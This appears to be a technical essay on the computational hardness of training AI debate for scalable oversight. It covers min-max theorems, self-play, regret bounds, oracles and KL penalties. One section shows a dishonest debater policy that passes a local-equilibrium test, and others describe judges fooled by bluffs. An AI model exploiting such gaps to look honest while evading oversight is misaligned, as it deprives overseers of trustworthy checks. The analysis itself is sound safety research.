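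On a box, this trick can fail at the boundary because cooperation may push one of Bob's variables to 0 where f still slopes steeply, and Bob could then raise f by moving back into the box. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* makes the related point that if both players followed the ordinary gradient of f, every local minimum would satisfy the conditions and a proof of PPAD-hardness would be hopeless.

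Debate payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so f is bounded. Its smoothness is less certain, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next and the slopes can grow with the weights. The result also covers only moderate accuracy. Hollender and Zampetakis prove that, even with two variables, no algorithm can keep its running time to a power of log(1/ε) unless every problem in PLS, a class of local-search problems, can be solved in polynomial time.

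Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also changes the problem. Bob maximises f, so the penalty on his weights y enters f with a minus sign. A large enough y then makes f arbitrarily low, and cooperative descent can therefore diverge, with gradients that keep growing.

So premise 3 is false when the weights are unbounded, f is smooth, and "equilibrium" means an approximate stationary point. This does little to help oversight, because Bob would have spent all of training lowering his own payoff, and nobody would use such a debater to expose false answers.

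### Self-play with one model

Let V(a, b) be Bob's average payoff when weights a play Alice and weights b play Bob. Suppose that two copies with weights x and y debate each question twice and swap roles in between. The second copy's average payoff is

f(x, y) = ½[V(x, y) − V(y, x)].

Exchanging x and y reverses the sign, so the game is symmetric in the sense of Anagnostides and colleagues. The symmetry holds even if Alice and Bob have different roles, as long as the debate is zero-sum and each copy plays both roles equally often.

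Training one shared network amounts to self-play in this game. Each update lowers V through the Alice role and raises it through the Bob role, and training can stop wherever the two effects cancel. At such a point, some change to the weights might still make the network a better Bob, but it would make the network an equally worse Alice. Two separate networks could not stop there, because their training stops only when neither can improve in its own role.

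The theorem that symmetric equilibria are hard to find in the worst case therefore applies to self-play on a bounded domain. Like the other theorems, it does not settle whether premise 4 is true.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove a related result for two players who run the same algorithm from the same starting point. It covers simultaneous gradient descent-ascent and the extragradient method, because players using these methods remain identical at every step of the games in the proof. It does not cover players who take turns to update, because they do not stay identical. Players that share a single network cannot avoid the result this way, because they have only one set of weights.

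The cooperative trick for unbounded weights does not work for self-play either. One counterexample is f(x, y) = sin(y − x), where x and y are single numbers. The function is smooth and bounded, and swapping the players reverses its sign. Each player gains by being slightly ahead of the other, as if every debating tactic lost to a slightly newer one. When x = y, Bob's slope is cos 0 = 1 for every shared value, so no symmetric stationary point exists. A shared weight would increase without limit while the average payoff stayed at zero. Separate networks could stop at y = x + π/2, where both slopes are zero.

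### A dishonest policy that passes the test

Suppose that Alice can make either an honest or a dishonest argument, and that against the current Bob the honest one would earn her 1 more. Her network outputs a number z, the logit of the honest argument, and a softmax turns it into a probability:

p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

Her expected payoff is a constant plus p, so its slope in z is p(1 − p). If p is 10⁻⁶ (z ≈ −13.8), the slope is also about 10⁻⁶.

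The formal test multiplies the slope by the farthest Alice could move z. If z can range from −20 to 20, she can raise it by at most 33.8, so the estimate of her possible gain is about 0.00003, and her policy passes at a tolerance of 0.0001. Rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1, as in the theorems, doesn't change this product. But if she moved z to 20, she would gain almost 1. The test does not detect this because it applies the current slope to the whole distance, while the actual slope rises to 0.25 halfway up the curve.

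Testing small moves instead of slopes does not necessarily help. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that if players can only move a distance shorter than ε/G, where G is the steepest slope of f, then every point counts as a local equilibrium. For ε = 0.001, this "trivial regime" covers moves of z up to 0.004 anywhere on the curve. The curve is so flat around Alice's dishonest policy that she could move z by as much as 6.9 and still gain less than 0.001.

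The test's result also depends on which parameters describe the policy. If Alice adjusted p directly, her slope would be 1, the test would estimate her possible gain at almost 1, and the same behaviour would fail. Buhl and her co-authors can refer to an equilibrium "over model weights or policies" because they mean a global one, in which no alternative policy would do better. The choice between weights and policies does matter for local tests, and training adjusts the weights. In a network, the slope in each weight is the slope in z times the effect of that weight on z, so the factor of 10⁻⁶ applies to the slope in every weight.

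Approximate stationary points can be very easy to find. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose from a fixed list of arguments by softmax. If each player has one argument with a logit far above the rest, the gradient of each player's expected payoff with respect to the logits is tiny, whatever the payoffs are. Finding such a point takes no queries. The worst-case theorems still hold, but they show that stationary points are hard to find in some games, which may not include games where networks can become very confident. The argument from hardness can therefore fail at this step even if training never finds an honest equilibrium.

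For the same reason, reaching such a point is poor evidence of honesty. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, Alice would need about ten million updates to raise her probability of making the honest argument from one in a million to one half, and training would appear to have converged for most of that time. The problem is worse in real training, which estimates the gradient from sampled debates. At the starting probability, she has about a 90% chance of never making the honest argument in 100,000 debates, and the training data would then be the same whether that argument earned 1 more or 1 less.

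## The comparison with NP-hard neural network training

Finding the best weights for a single neural network is also hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains language models with billions of weights. Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't imply failure in practice. The hardness results for single networks are closer to practice than the min-max theorems in one respect, because their hard instances are actual networks and data sets.

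### How hard it is to train one network

In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n binary inputs and three nodes. Two hidden nodes receive all the inputs, and an output node receives the outputs of the hidden nodes. Each node computes whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Deciding whether any weights and thresholds reproduce a given list of training examples is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and in NP. This holds even when the number of examples is only proportional to n.

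The proof encodes Set-Splitting, the puzzle of dividing items into two parts so that no listed group falls wholly within one part. Take items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes a training example with a single 1 (100, 010 or 001) and the answer "no". Each group becomes an example with 1s for its members (110 or 011) and the answer "yes", and 000 is also a "yes". Each hidden node cuts off some of the single-item examples from 000, and six extra examples ensure that the output node answers "yes" only if neither hidden node has cut the input off. A node that cut off both 100 and 010 would also cut off 110, because the weights add up, and the network would then get 110 wrong. The items that the two nodes cut off therefore give a valid split, such as {1, 3} and {2}.

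In *Training Neural Networks is ∃R-complete* (2021), Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow classified the general problem more exactly. They proved that deciding whether some weights bring the total error down to a given threshold is complete for ∃R, the "existential theory of the reals". ∃R is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger. The result holds even for one hidden layer, three outputs, data consisting of 0s and 1s, a threshold of zero error, and nodes that pass on their weighted sums unchanged. In such a network, weights multiply along a path and add where paths meet, so fitting each training example exactly means satisfying a set of polynomial equations in the weights. For instance, if two inputs of 1 reach an output through weights x and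 y and the target is 0, then x + y must equal 0.

Abrahamsen and colleagues give three reasons for caution about their result. They designed the architecture to be particularly difficult to train. They proved only that finding the exact optimum is hard, and do not know whether getting within ε of it is hard. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real training uses numbers of 32 bits or fewer. They therefore treat the result as an indication of practical difficulty, not "an ultimate truth".

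Later work dealt with two of these points. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (2023), Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues proved the same result for ordinary networks with only two inputs and two outputs, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The neurons are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Some of the training datasets can be fit perfectly only with irrational weights, even though all the data are whole numbers.

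*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) considers training when the weights must have a reasonable number of digits. Under this limit, training ReLU networks drops from ∃R-complete to NP-complete, which is easier in theory but still hard in the worst case. Computing their exact gradient takes polynomial time. For deep networks whose neurons apply a polynomial such as x², training is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

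### Explanations of why training works anyway

Researchers have proved only parts of the usual explanations. One is overparameterization, the use of more weights than the data require. Bertschinger and colleagues note that if a two-layer network has more hidden neurons than there are data points, and no two points contradict each other, then some weights fit every point exactly, so the question of whether a perfect fit exists becomes trivial. But gradient descent might still fail to find those weights, and language models are often far from overparameterized. For example, Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, about 1,700 tokens per weight.

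Other proofs about overparameterization consider infinitely wide networks. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that any stationary point in this limit is a global minimum with zero loss, but it assumes that training converges. *Global Convergence of Second-order Dynamics in Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) proves convergence for infinitely wide two-layer networks if the updates include random noise. Without the noise, some stationary points may not be global minima.

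Another plausible explanation is that developers accept approximate optima, but no general theorem shows that this is enough. Blum and Rivest describe an earlier result by J. Stephen Judd, who proved that for some irregular networks it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights give the right output on even two thirds of the examples.

Training might also succeed because the loss is close to convex along the path training takes. In a convex problem, the downhill direction always points at least partly towards the minimum. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, compared the downhill direction at each step with the direction towards the end point of an earlier run. For CIFAR-10 (a set of small images) and the language model BERT, the two agreed well enough for standard convex arguments to apply, though with guarantees ten times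 weaker for BERT. For GPT-2 and the larger image set ImageNet, the downhill direction on balance pointed away from the end point. Near-convexity therefore does not explain why GPT-2 trains successfully.

Real data may be easier than the data sets in the proofs. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for one family of data distributions, a gradient method that trains one layer at a time can learn functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. But well-behaved inputs are not enough without a favorable relationship between inputs and answers. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient methods with ordinary batch sizes need exponentially many steps to learn certain functions, even when the inputs follow a normal or uniform distribution and a small network with one hidden layer can compute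 the functions.

Finally, developers can change the architecture. Blum and Rivest give an example where this helps, a three-node network that outputs "yes" when exactly one of its two hidden nodes is active. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But for binary inputs, a single node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any examples the three-node network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. This works because the three-node network's output depends only on the sign of the product of its two hidden nodes' weighted sums, and that product is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products.

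Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, generalised the idea. They showed that for every ReLU architecture of fixed size, there is another of the same depth that is at least as expressive and can be trained to optimality in polynomial time. Their algorithm needs each hidden neuron to feed at most one other neuron, which can be arranged by making a separate copy of a neuron for each neuron it feeds. But the exponent of the polynomial depends on the size of the network, so the theorem does not explain how gradient descent trains large networks.

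*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient number of hidden neurons is also NP-hard, even with one input and one output. Developers can avoid this problem by using a network larger than necessary.

### Local solutions in minimisation and in games

The hardness results for single networks concern global optima. In his lecture slides *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, Daskalakis argues that learning by one agent differs from learning by several in how hard local solutions are to find. For a single network, he cites a theoretical guarantee that gradient descent efficiently finds local minima and an empirical finding that local minima are good enough. When networks train against each other, even local equilibria are intractable in general. In practice, he writes, gradient descent against gradient descent is "cyclic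 or chaotic", and making it find a good solution is a hard engineering challenge.

In his slides, he asks whether the cause is intractability, the wrong method or a lack of structure. The standard recipe is to add data, computing power and larger networks, and he concludes that it is not clear how to extend it to several agents, though he labels this a debatable opinion. In an article by Bhatia and Rashtchian in *ALT Highlights*, based on an interview with him, he predicts that multi-agent problems will need much stronger built-in assumptions that draw on expertise about the problem. His argument allows for success in particular games if their designers supply the right structure.

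The guarantee for a single network is slightly weaker than the slides suggest, though the contrast with min-max problems still holds. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, note that gradient descent can efficiently find points that are saddle points, where the loss still curves downwards in some direction. They prove that avoiding these saddle points is PLS-hard on a bounded domain, even with two variables. But for one standard version of the problem, some algorithms run in time polynomial in 1/ε, so the hardness matters only at very high accuracy.

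The difficulty in games comes from the players' opposing objectives, not from the number of players. Two networks that lower a shared loss are together one larger network running gradient descent. If the money runs out when that loss has fallen from 3 to 2, the developer still has a better network than at the start. By contrast, simultaneous gradient steps in the game f(x, y) = xy move the players away from the solution. Premise 3 is a more serious obstacle for oversight than NP-hardness is for ordinary training, because it rules out a general guarantee even for the modest goal that gradient descent reliably achieves with one network.

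### Whether practice needs stationary points

A defender of debate can reply that developers need networks that behave well, not stationary points. Ordinary training supports this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* that the weights of large networks do not settle at a stationary point even when the loss has stabilised.

Some training losses have no suitable stationary point. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so the prediction error has no slope in the direction that scales those weights. Adding weight decay gives the loss a slope in that direction, which nothing cancels. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) uses an argument of this kind to show that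 such a loss has no stationary points, except very sharp ones that appear because practical normalisation layers include a small constant. Gradient descent can still lower the loss in the long run, though not at every step.

Gradients may even grow during training. In Defazio's language-model run, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. He attributes this to an interaction between weight decay, normalisation and the falling learning rate. He measured gradients on small batches, where noise dominates, so the increase is weak evidence about the slope of the average loss.

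*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) describes how networks can be useful without convergence. The weights keep moving, but the loss averaged over a long period approaches the same value regardless of where training began. The paper assumes this property and does not derive it. If debate training had a similar property, debaters could cycle through many strategies and still give honest answers at almost every point in the cycle.

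The reply is therefore a good objection to treating non-convergence as failure. But it works for ordinary training because the loss measures good behaviour, at least roughly. Debate rewards don't measure it, because they always average zero in self-play and a fallible judge can reward wrong answers. A developer would need other evidence of honesty on questions the judge cannot answer alone. Accepting the reply also means giving up premise 2, and with it the existing safety case for debate.

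### Functions that defeat training in practice

Hardness results sometimes predict experimental results. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, chose a random subset of d input bits and trained networks to determine whether the number of 1s in that subset was odd or even. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, which is enough to represent any such parity function. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

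This happens because the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is the right one. There are 2^d possible subsets, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient across them is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset has a typical size of at most G/32,768. In batches of a few hundred examples, sampling noise hides a signal that small. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger or deeper network does not help unless it makes G enormous.

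Yet Gaussian elimination solves the task easily with slightly more than d examples, because each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. A shortage of stationary points does not explain the failure, and the authors note that bad local minima and saddle points do not seem to cause any of the failures they studied.

Extra supervision can make training succeed on a similar task. Each input was a list of k images of sloping lines, and the correct answer depended on whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Networks trained only on the final answer improved much more slowly than networks that were also given the direction of each slope, and for large k they made no progress. The networks without the extra labels did worse even though they had 20,000 updates and the others had 2,500.

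Each of Song and colleagues' hard functions adds up a hidden subset of the n inputs and applies a nearly periodic function to the sum. A sharpness parameter s sets how fast that function oscillates. Their theorem covers methods that learn about the data only by querying averages with limited accuracy, including gradient descent on batches. The number of queries these methods need to do noticeably better than always giving the same answer is exponential in n.

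They tested this prediction with 50,000 training examples, 1,000 test examples and 50, 100 or 200 inputs. For each setting, they trained ReLU and sigmoid networks with one, two or four hidden layers and between 4n and 8n neurons per layer. They tried three learning rates and three batch sizes, and kept the lowest test error. Once s√n passed about 5, or s = 0.5 with 100 inputs, the trained networks did no better than a constant answer. At this point, if the subset contains half the inputs and each input has variance 1, one standard deviation of the sum covers about 0.9 of the wave's period. Typical inputs therefore span more than a full oscillation, and the averages largely cancel out.

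*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that the theorem does not rule out gradient descent with large batches, which give more accurate averages. This gap matters in practice. The 2020 paper proves bounds for one-layer networks that are typically quasi-polynomial in the number of hidden units.

These results predicted failure because they apply to typical members of an explicit family, and the experimenters drew their tasks from that family. They also identify what goes wrong at sizes a laboratory can test. The min-max query bound of May 2026 does neither. A comparable prediction for oversight would need a family of debates in which the gradient typically carries almost no information about which arguments are honest.

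### What the comparison supports

Neural network training is NP-hard in the worst case but often succeeds in practice, so worst-case hardness does not imply practical failure. Someone who expects debate training to fail therefore needs evidence for premise 4 beyond the theorems.

But success with single networks does not show that premise 4 is false. Benign data and a free choice of architecture are two possible explanations for that success, and both could help with debate, since its designers choose the questions, the rules and the networks. However, when the players have opposed aims, they no longer share a single loss that falls as the network improves, which is the main practical advantage of minimisation. The proofs about very wide networks also concern a single loss, so games need separate results. To settle whether oversight training works, researchers have to study the structure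 of oversight games and run experiments on them.

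## Structure and weaker goals that could make oversight games tractable

The worst-case theorems allow f to be any smooth function of two lists of numbers. Debates have more structure than that, and some kinds of structure make equilibria easy to compute, at least in principle. Developers might also be able to settle for something weaker than an equilibrium.

### One debate as a tree, a table and two networks

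In the earlier debate about code, with the judge who falls for bluffs about correct code, Bob earns −0.6 for testing correct code and +0.6 for bluffing about it. If the code is flawed, he earns +0.8 for testing it and −1.0 for bluffing. We assume for now that Bob knows whether Alice's code is correct or flawed.

The game tree branches first on Alice's submission and then on Bob's reply. Backward induction solves it by working back from the final outcomes. Bob's best reply is to bluff if the code is correct, which gets him +0.6, and to test it if it is flawed, which gets him +0.8. Alice therefore submits correct code. This method visits each position once, so its running time is linear in the size of the tree.

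As a table, the game has a row for each submission and a column for each of Bob's complete plans, such as "bluff if the code is correct, test if it is flawed". He has four plans. If he cannot tell which code Alice has submitted, he has only two, "test" and "bluff", and the players have to randomise. Mixed strategies turn the table into a linear program. Alice chooses the probability q of submitting flawed code so as to minimise v, the most that Bob can earn, subject to

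−0.6(1 − q) + 0.8q ≤ v and 0.6(1 − q) − 1.0q ≤ v.

Each of Bob's plans gives one inequality. The solution is q = 0.4, as before, and v = −0.04. A larger table adds variables and inequalities, but the inequalities stay linear, so algorithms can still solve the program in time polynomial in the size of the table.

If the players are networks, Alice's network outputs a logit z, which a softmax turns into q. Bob's payoff is linear in q but S-shaped in z, convex on one side of zero and concave on the other. The same holds for Bob's own probability and logit. The game is therefore convex-concave in the probabilities but nonconvex-nonconcave in the logits.

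Efficient algorithms exist for games written out as trees or tables, but trees and tables for language are far too large. Suppose that each debater speaks ten sentences and chooses each one from 1,000 options, which gives each debater 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible speeches. If they write their speeches in advance, the table has 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. If they take turns, the tree has 10⁶⁰ complete debates, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them per second would need 10⁴² seconds. A table for the turn-taking version would be larger still, because every plan must include a reply to everything the opponent might say. Representing the debaters as neural networks avoids writing out the tree or table, but makes the optimization problem nonconvex.

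### Low regret and the average of training

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned over many rounds by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. In a zero-sum game with a finite payoff table, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, even if neither is trying to find one.

To see why, let V be Bob's average payoff per round, and let a and b be Alice's and Bob's average regrets. Let x̄ be the mixed strategy that averages all of Alice's play, and ȳ the one that averages Bob's. Payoffs are linear in probabilities, so any fixed strategy would have earned Bob the same average payoff over the run as it earns against x̄. His average regret is b, so no strategy can earn him more than V + b against x̄. By the same reasoning, no strategy of Alice's can hold him below V − a when he plays ȳ. The exploitability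 of the pair (x̄, ȳ) is how much the players could gain in total if each switched to a best response. It is at most the difference between these two limits, which is a + b. If each average regret is 0.01, exploitability is at most 0.02.

This guarantee covers the average policy over training, but developers usually deploy the final network. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that the current policy may oscillate around the equilibrium while the average converges. In the code debate without Bob's inside knowledge, Alice's network might switch between submitting only correct code and only flawed code, with an average of 40% flawed. If training stopped during a flawed phase, the deployed network would submit flawed code every time.

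Averaging the weights does not solve this, because the payoff is not linear in the weights. Suppose a logit is 10 for half of training and −2 for the other half. The average probability is about 0.56, but the average logit is 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. To deploy the true average, a developer would have to store networks from throughout training and pick one at random for each question. Munos and colleagues consider the memory required a serious drawback for large language models.

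Low-regret learning also works in trees where players do not see everything, which backward induction cannot handle. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (2024) describes counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method that runs a small learner at every decision point. If a player never forgets what it has seen, its total regret is at most the sum of its learners' regrets. But in the ten-sentence debate, Alice would need more than 10⁵⁴ learners.

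### Oracles in place of enumeration

Standard low-regret algorithms for games written as tables keep a weight for every strategy. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) estimated that a language debate has perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies and said that none of the algorithms in his own book on the subject would be useful. He proposed treating the AI as an optimization oracle, a subroutine that returns the best strategy without listing the alternatives.

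Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, had already worked out how much such an oracle helps. Given any mixed strategy of the opponent, their oracle returns a best response in one time step. For an N × N zero-sum table, they gave an algorithm that uses the oracle to find an approximate equilibrium in about √N steps, compared with about N steps without it. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and it only has to find the game's value to within 1/4. In the ten-sentence debate, √N is 10¹⁵, which would take about 32,000 years at a thousand steps per second.

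Perfect replies help so little because the hard tables contain a hidden local-search problem. In these tables, a best response makes only one small improvement on the current position, and reaching the solution can take about √N improvements. A debate would be like this if the best reply to each tactic were only slightly better than the tactic and gave no information about later improvements. Like the min-max theorems, the result is about the worst table, and Hazan and Koren do not claim that debates produce such tables.

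They also draw a conclusion about continuous strategies, which are closer to weight training. If the losses have bounded slopes and each strategy is a list of d numbers, achieving low regret can take time exponential in d, even with an oracle that solves the corresponding one-off optimization problem. A safety case that required low regret instead of equilibrium would therefore still need to rely on some special property of debates.

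*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gets past the square-root barrier by assuming a stronger oracle. This "smooth" oracle adds a random number to each strategy's past total and returns the strategy with the highest sum. A player who always chose the strategy with the highest past total would be predictable, and an opponent could exploit every switch. The random numbers make small changes in the totals unlikely to change the choice. With N strategies, a known algorithm that calls this oracle once per round has regret of order √(T ln N) after T rounds. For N = 10³⁰, ln N is about 69, so reaching an average regret of 0.01 per round takes roughly 700,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

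A smooth oracle can't always be built efficiently from a best-response oracle, because otherwise the square-root lower bound would be false. A language model would therefore need some ability beyond finding best responses to act as a smooth oracle. When the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, as in Chen and colleagues' main algorithm, taking the noisy maximum is the same as sampling each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Language models do sample their sentences, but the probabilities would have to track the total payoffs of 10³⁰ speeches.

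The main algorithm of Chen and colleagues also limits internal regret, the payoff a player lost by not replacing one particular strategy with another every time they used it. In games with huge numbers of strategies, low internal regret is weak evidence of good play by itself, because a player who picks at random from 10³⁰ speeches uses each one so rarely that replacing it would gain almost nothing. Ordinary low regret is enough for zero-sum debate, but when players' interests are not directly opposed, as in prover-verifier games, low internal regret supports a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which players may correlate their choices.

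They tried the idea on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. The judge chose the correct answer more often when noise was added to its scores and the debaters' words were sampled than in a noise-free control (p = 0.045, one-tailed). The evidence is weak because they compared three noisy versions with the control and trained no debaters. Hazan described the algorithm itself as not yet practical.

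*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds the assumption that r of each player's N strategies are good, meaning that each does better than every strategy outside this group whatever the opponent does. The algorithm starts from one strategy, repeatedly adds best responses, and runs an ordinary learner on the resulting short list. Only good strategies can join the list, because a bad one is never a best response. Over T rounds, the regret for swapping any strategies for any others then grows as √(T r³ log r), which does not depend on N. The algorithm still needs a smooth oracle to also keep ordinary regret low in games without this structure.

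Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that the good strategies might be the grammatical sentences or the relevant arguments. But if just 10 of the 1,000 options for each sentence make sense, a ten-sentence speech has 10¹⁰ good versions. That number is r, so r³ is 10³⁰, which is the total number of possible speeches. The bound is therefore useful only if very few speeches are good. A developer also couldn't define the good strategies as the honest ones, because that would assume that honest speeches always beat dishonest ones, which is what debate is supposed to bring about.

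### A concave or best-responding opponent

If f is concave in Bob's variables, his best response is easy to compute. Alice can then minimise

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y)

as if she were alone, and φ measures her progress in the way that a loss does for a single network. This gives only a local solution for Alice, and only to moderate accuracy. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2025), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, prove that finding a stationary point is still CLS-hard when the tolerance may have many digits. Their functions are very simple, with no term that multiplies two of Bob's variables together.

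A debate would have this structure if Bob chose from a fixed list of objections. Language-model debate lacks it because Bob is a network that writes its own objections, and f is not concave in the network's weights.

A developer could instead train Bob to a best response after every change to Alice. This also turns Alice's problem into minimising φ, without requiring concavity. Kirchner and colleagues' alternating scheme is similar, because each prover trains against a verifier that is fixed for the round. But finding Bob's best weights is a nonconvex problem, which is hard in the worst case, and φ can have many local minima. If training doesn't find Bob's best response, he earns less than φ(x), so Alice looks harder to beat than she is.

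Training against a fixed opponent can fall short. Munos and colleagues trained one summarisation model only to beat the initial model, and it won 94% of comparisons against it. A model trained by self-play won 98% against the same opponent. PaLM 2, a separate language model, judged the comparisons, so a mismatch between its judgments and the training reward could also explain the gap.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

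Munos and colleagues study a game in which two players each write a response to a prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. They subtract from each player's payoff τ times the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between its policy and a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

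They also give an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose current policy converges, so nobody has to store an average. In each update, the player faces a blend of its current policy and the reference policy and shifts probability towards the responses that do well against it. After T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

For τ = 0.1, about 80,000 updates bring it down to 0.01. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves convergence at the same 1/T rate for a more standard algorithm, online mirror descent.

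The bound Munos and colleagues prove does not include the number of possible responses, which is encouraging for large games. But each exact update changes the probability of every response, so the proof applies to policies written out as tables. The theorem does not cover the gradient methods, inspired by Nash-MD, that they use for neural networks.

Debate developers can easily add such a penalty, and it is already common in language-model training. But the players then converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so a penalty strong enough to make the game easy can preserve the dishonesty that training was meant to remove. In the earlier example, Alice makes an honest argument with probability one in a million, although it would earn her 1 more than the dishonest one. If that is the reference policy, her best penalised response multiplies the odds of honesty by e^(1/τ). For τ = 0.1,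 the factor is about 22,000, and she is honest only 2% of the time. For τ = 0.05, it is about 485 million, and she is honest 99.8% of the time. However, halving τ quadruples the number of updates that the bound requires.

### Hidden convexity

The code debate is convex-concave in the probabilities, but parameterising them with logits hides this. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, ask when gradient training can exploit such hidden structure. They study one parameterised policy that plays against itself in the penalised preference game, and say they cannot guarantee global convergence without further assumptions.

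Their key assumption is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Apart from an error term, it requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of how much an opponent could still exploit the policy. Training can then stall only near an equilibrium. If the condition holds and the KL penalty is strong enough, simple self-play converges. A second version of the algorithm also penalizes moving away from a recent copy of the policy, and it converges without a minimum strength for the KL penalty. Both results apply to self-play with one network, where the theorem on symmetric equilibria rules out a guarantee for games in general.

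The condition can fail, as it does for the dishonest Alice, who could gain almost 1 but whose slope is about 10⁻⁶. Tiapkin and colleagues establish the condition for simple softmax policies by adding a step that restricts the parameters, though the constants may depend on the reference policy. A common restriction is to give every option a minimum probability. In the ten-sentence debate, a minimum for all 10³⁰ speeches could be at most 10⁻³⁰, and the slopes could be correspondingly small.

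Wider networks would remove only part of the nonconvexity. A very wide network can represent almost any policy, and in one much-studied limit its outputs respond almost linearly to changes in its weights. But a language model's outputs are logits, and the payoff is not convex in the logits because probabilities are an S-shaped function of them at any width.

### Learning what the judge accepts

Research on oracles usually takes the payoff table as fixed and the equilibrium answer as correct. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that debaters also have to learn what the judge will accept. In each round of their model, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and argues for that answer, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and nobody tells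 them the true answers. The aim is for the Proposer to give few wrong answers.

They bound the number of mistakes without mentioning equilibrium. Call a round irrefutable if the Proposer gives the right answer with arguments that no reply can defeat. Suppose that U of T rounds are irrefutable, and that the Proposer loses P rounds and the Responder loses R. A Proposer who knew the judge could win every round, so its regret is P. The Responder cannot avoid losing irrefutable rounds, so its regret is R − U. If the judge is reliable, mistakes happen only in the other T − U rounds. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T = P + R, and therefore

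mistakes ≤ P + (R − U).

The number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets. This bound covers every answer given during training, so it holds even if the final networks are not at equilibrium. But this kind of regret is demanding, because it is measured against players who know the judge, not against the best single strategy in hindsight. The oracle algorithms do not guarantee that it will be low.

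Lechner and colleagues then show that debaters who minimise their worst-case losses can learn nothing. In their example, the same question comes up every round, and one of two arguments is decisive. If the Proposer uses the decisive argument, the judge announces the truth, and otherwise the judge repeats whatever the Responder says. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after a loss. In the worst case the Responder loses every round whatever it does, so even always agreeing is optimal by this standard. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer then never loses and every round is a mistake, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4. A Responder that minimises regret always disagrees, and the expected number of mistakes is then at most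 1.5.

This failure is less alarming for ordinary training. Reinforcement learning rewards the Responder for the rounds it wins, so it would favour disagreeing here. But the example shows that debate can go wrong permanently if the Responder stops contesting false answers.

In another example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. One question is easy, because any debate about it reveals the answer. On the others, the Proposer has to guess which argument will work and may lose half of the T rounds. Its worst-case regret is therefore T/2, even if it guesses at random on the easy question forever. But a Proposer that remembered the verdict would also minimise worst-case regret, so opposition does not force the mistakes.

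Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative debate. For each set of possible judges, they define a debate learning dimension and prove that it equals the smallest mistake bound that deterministic cooperating debaters can guarantee. The theorem limits mistakes but not computation, since the optimal debaters keep track of every judge consistent with the verdicts so far. Cooperation would also be hard to train, because a developer who cannot observe the true answers cannot directly reward the debaters for achieving their shared goal of making few mistakes.

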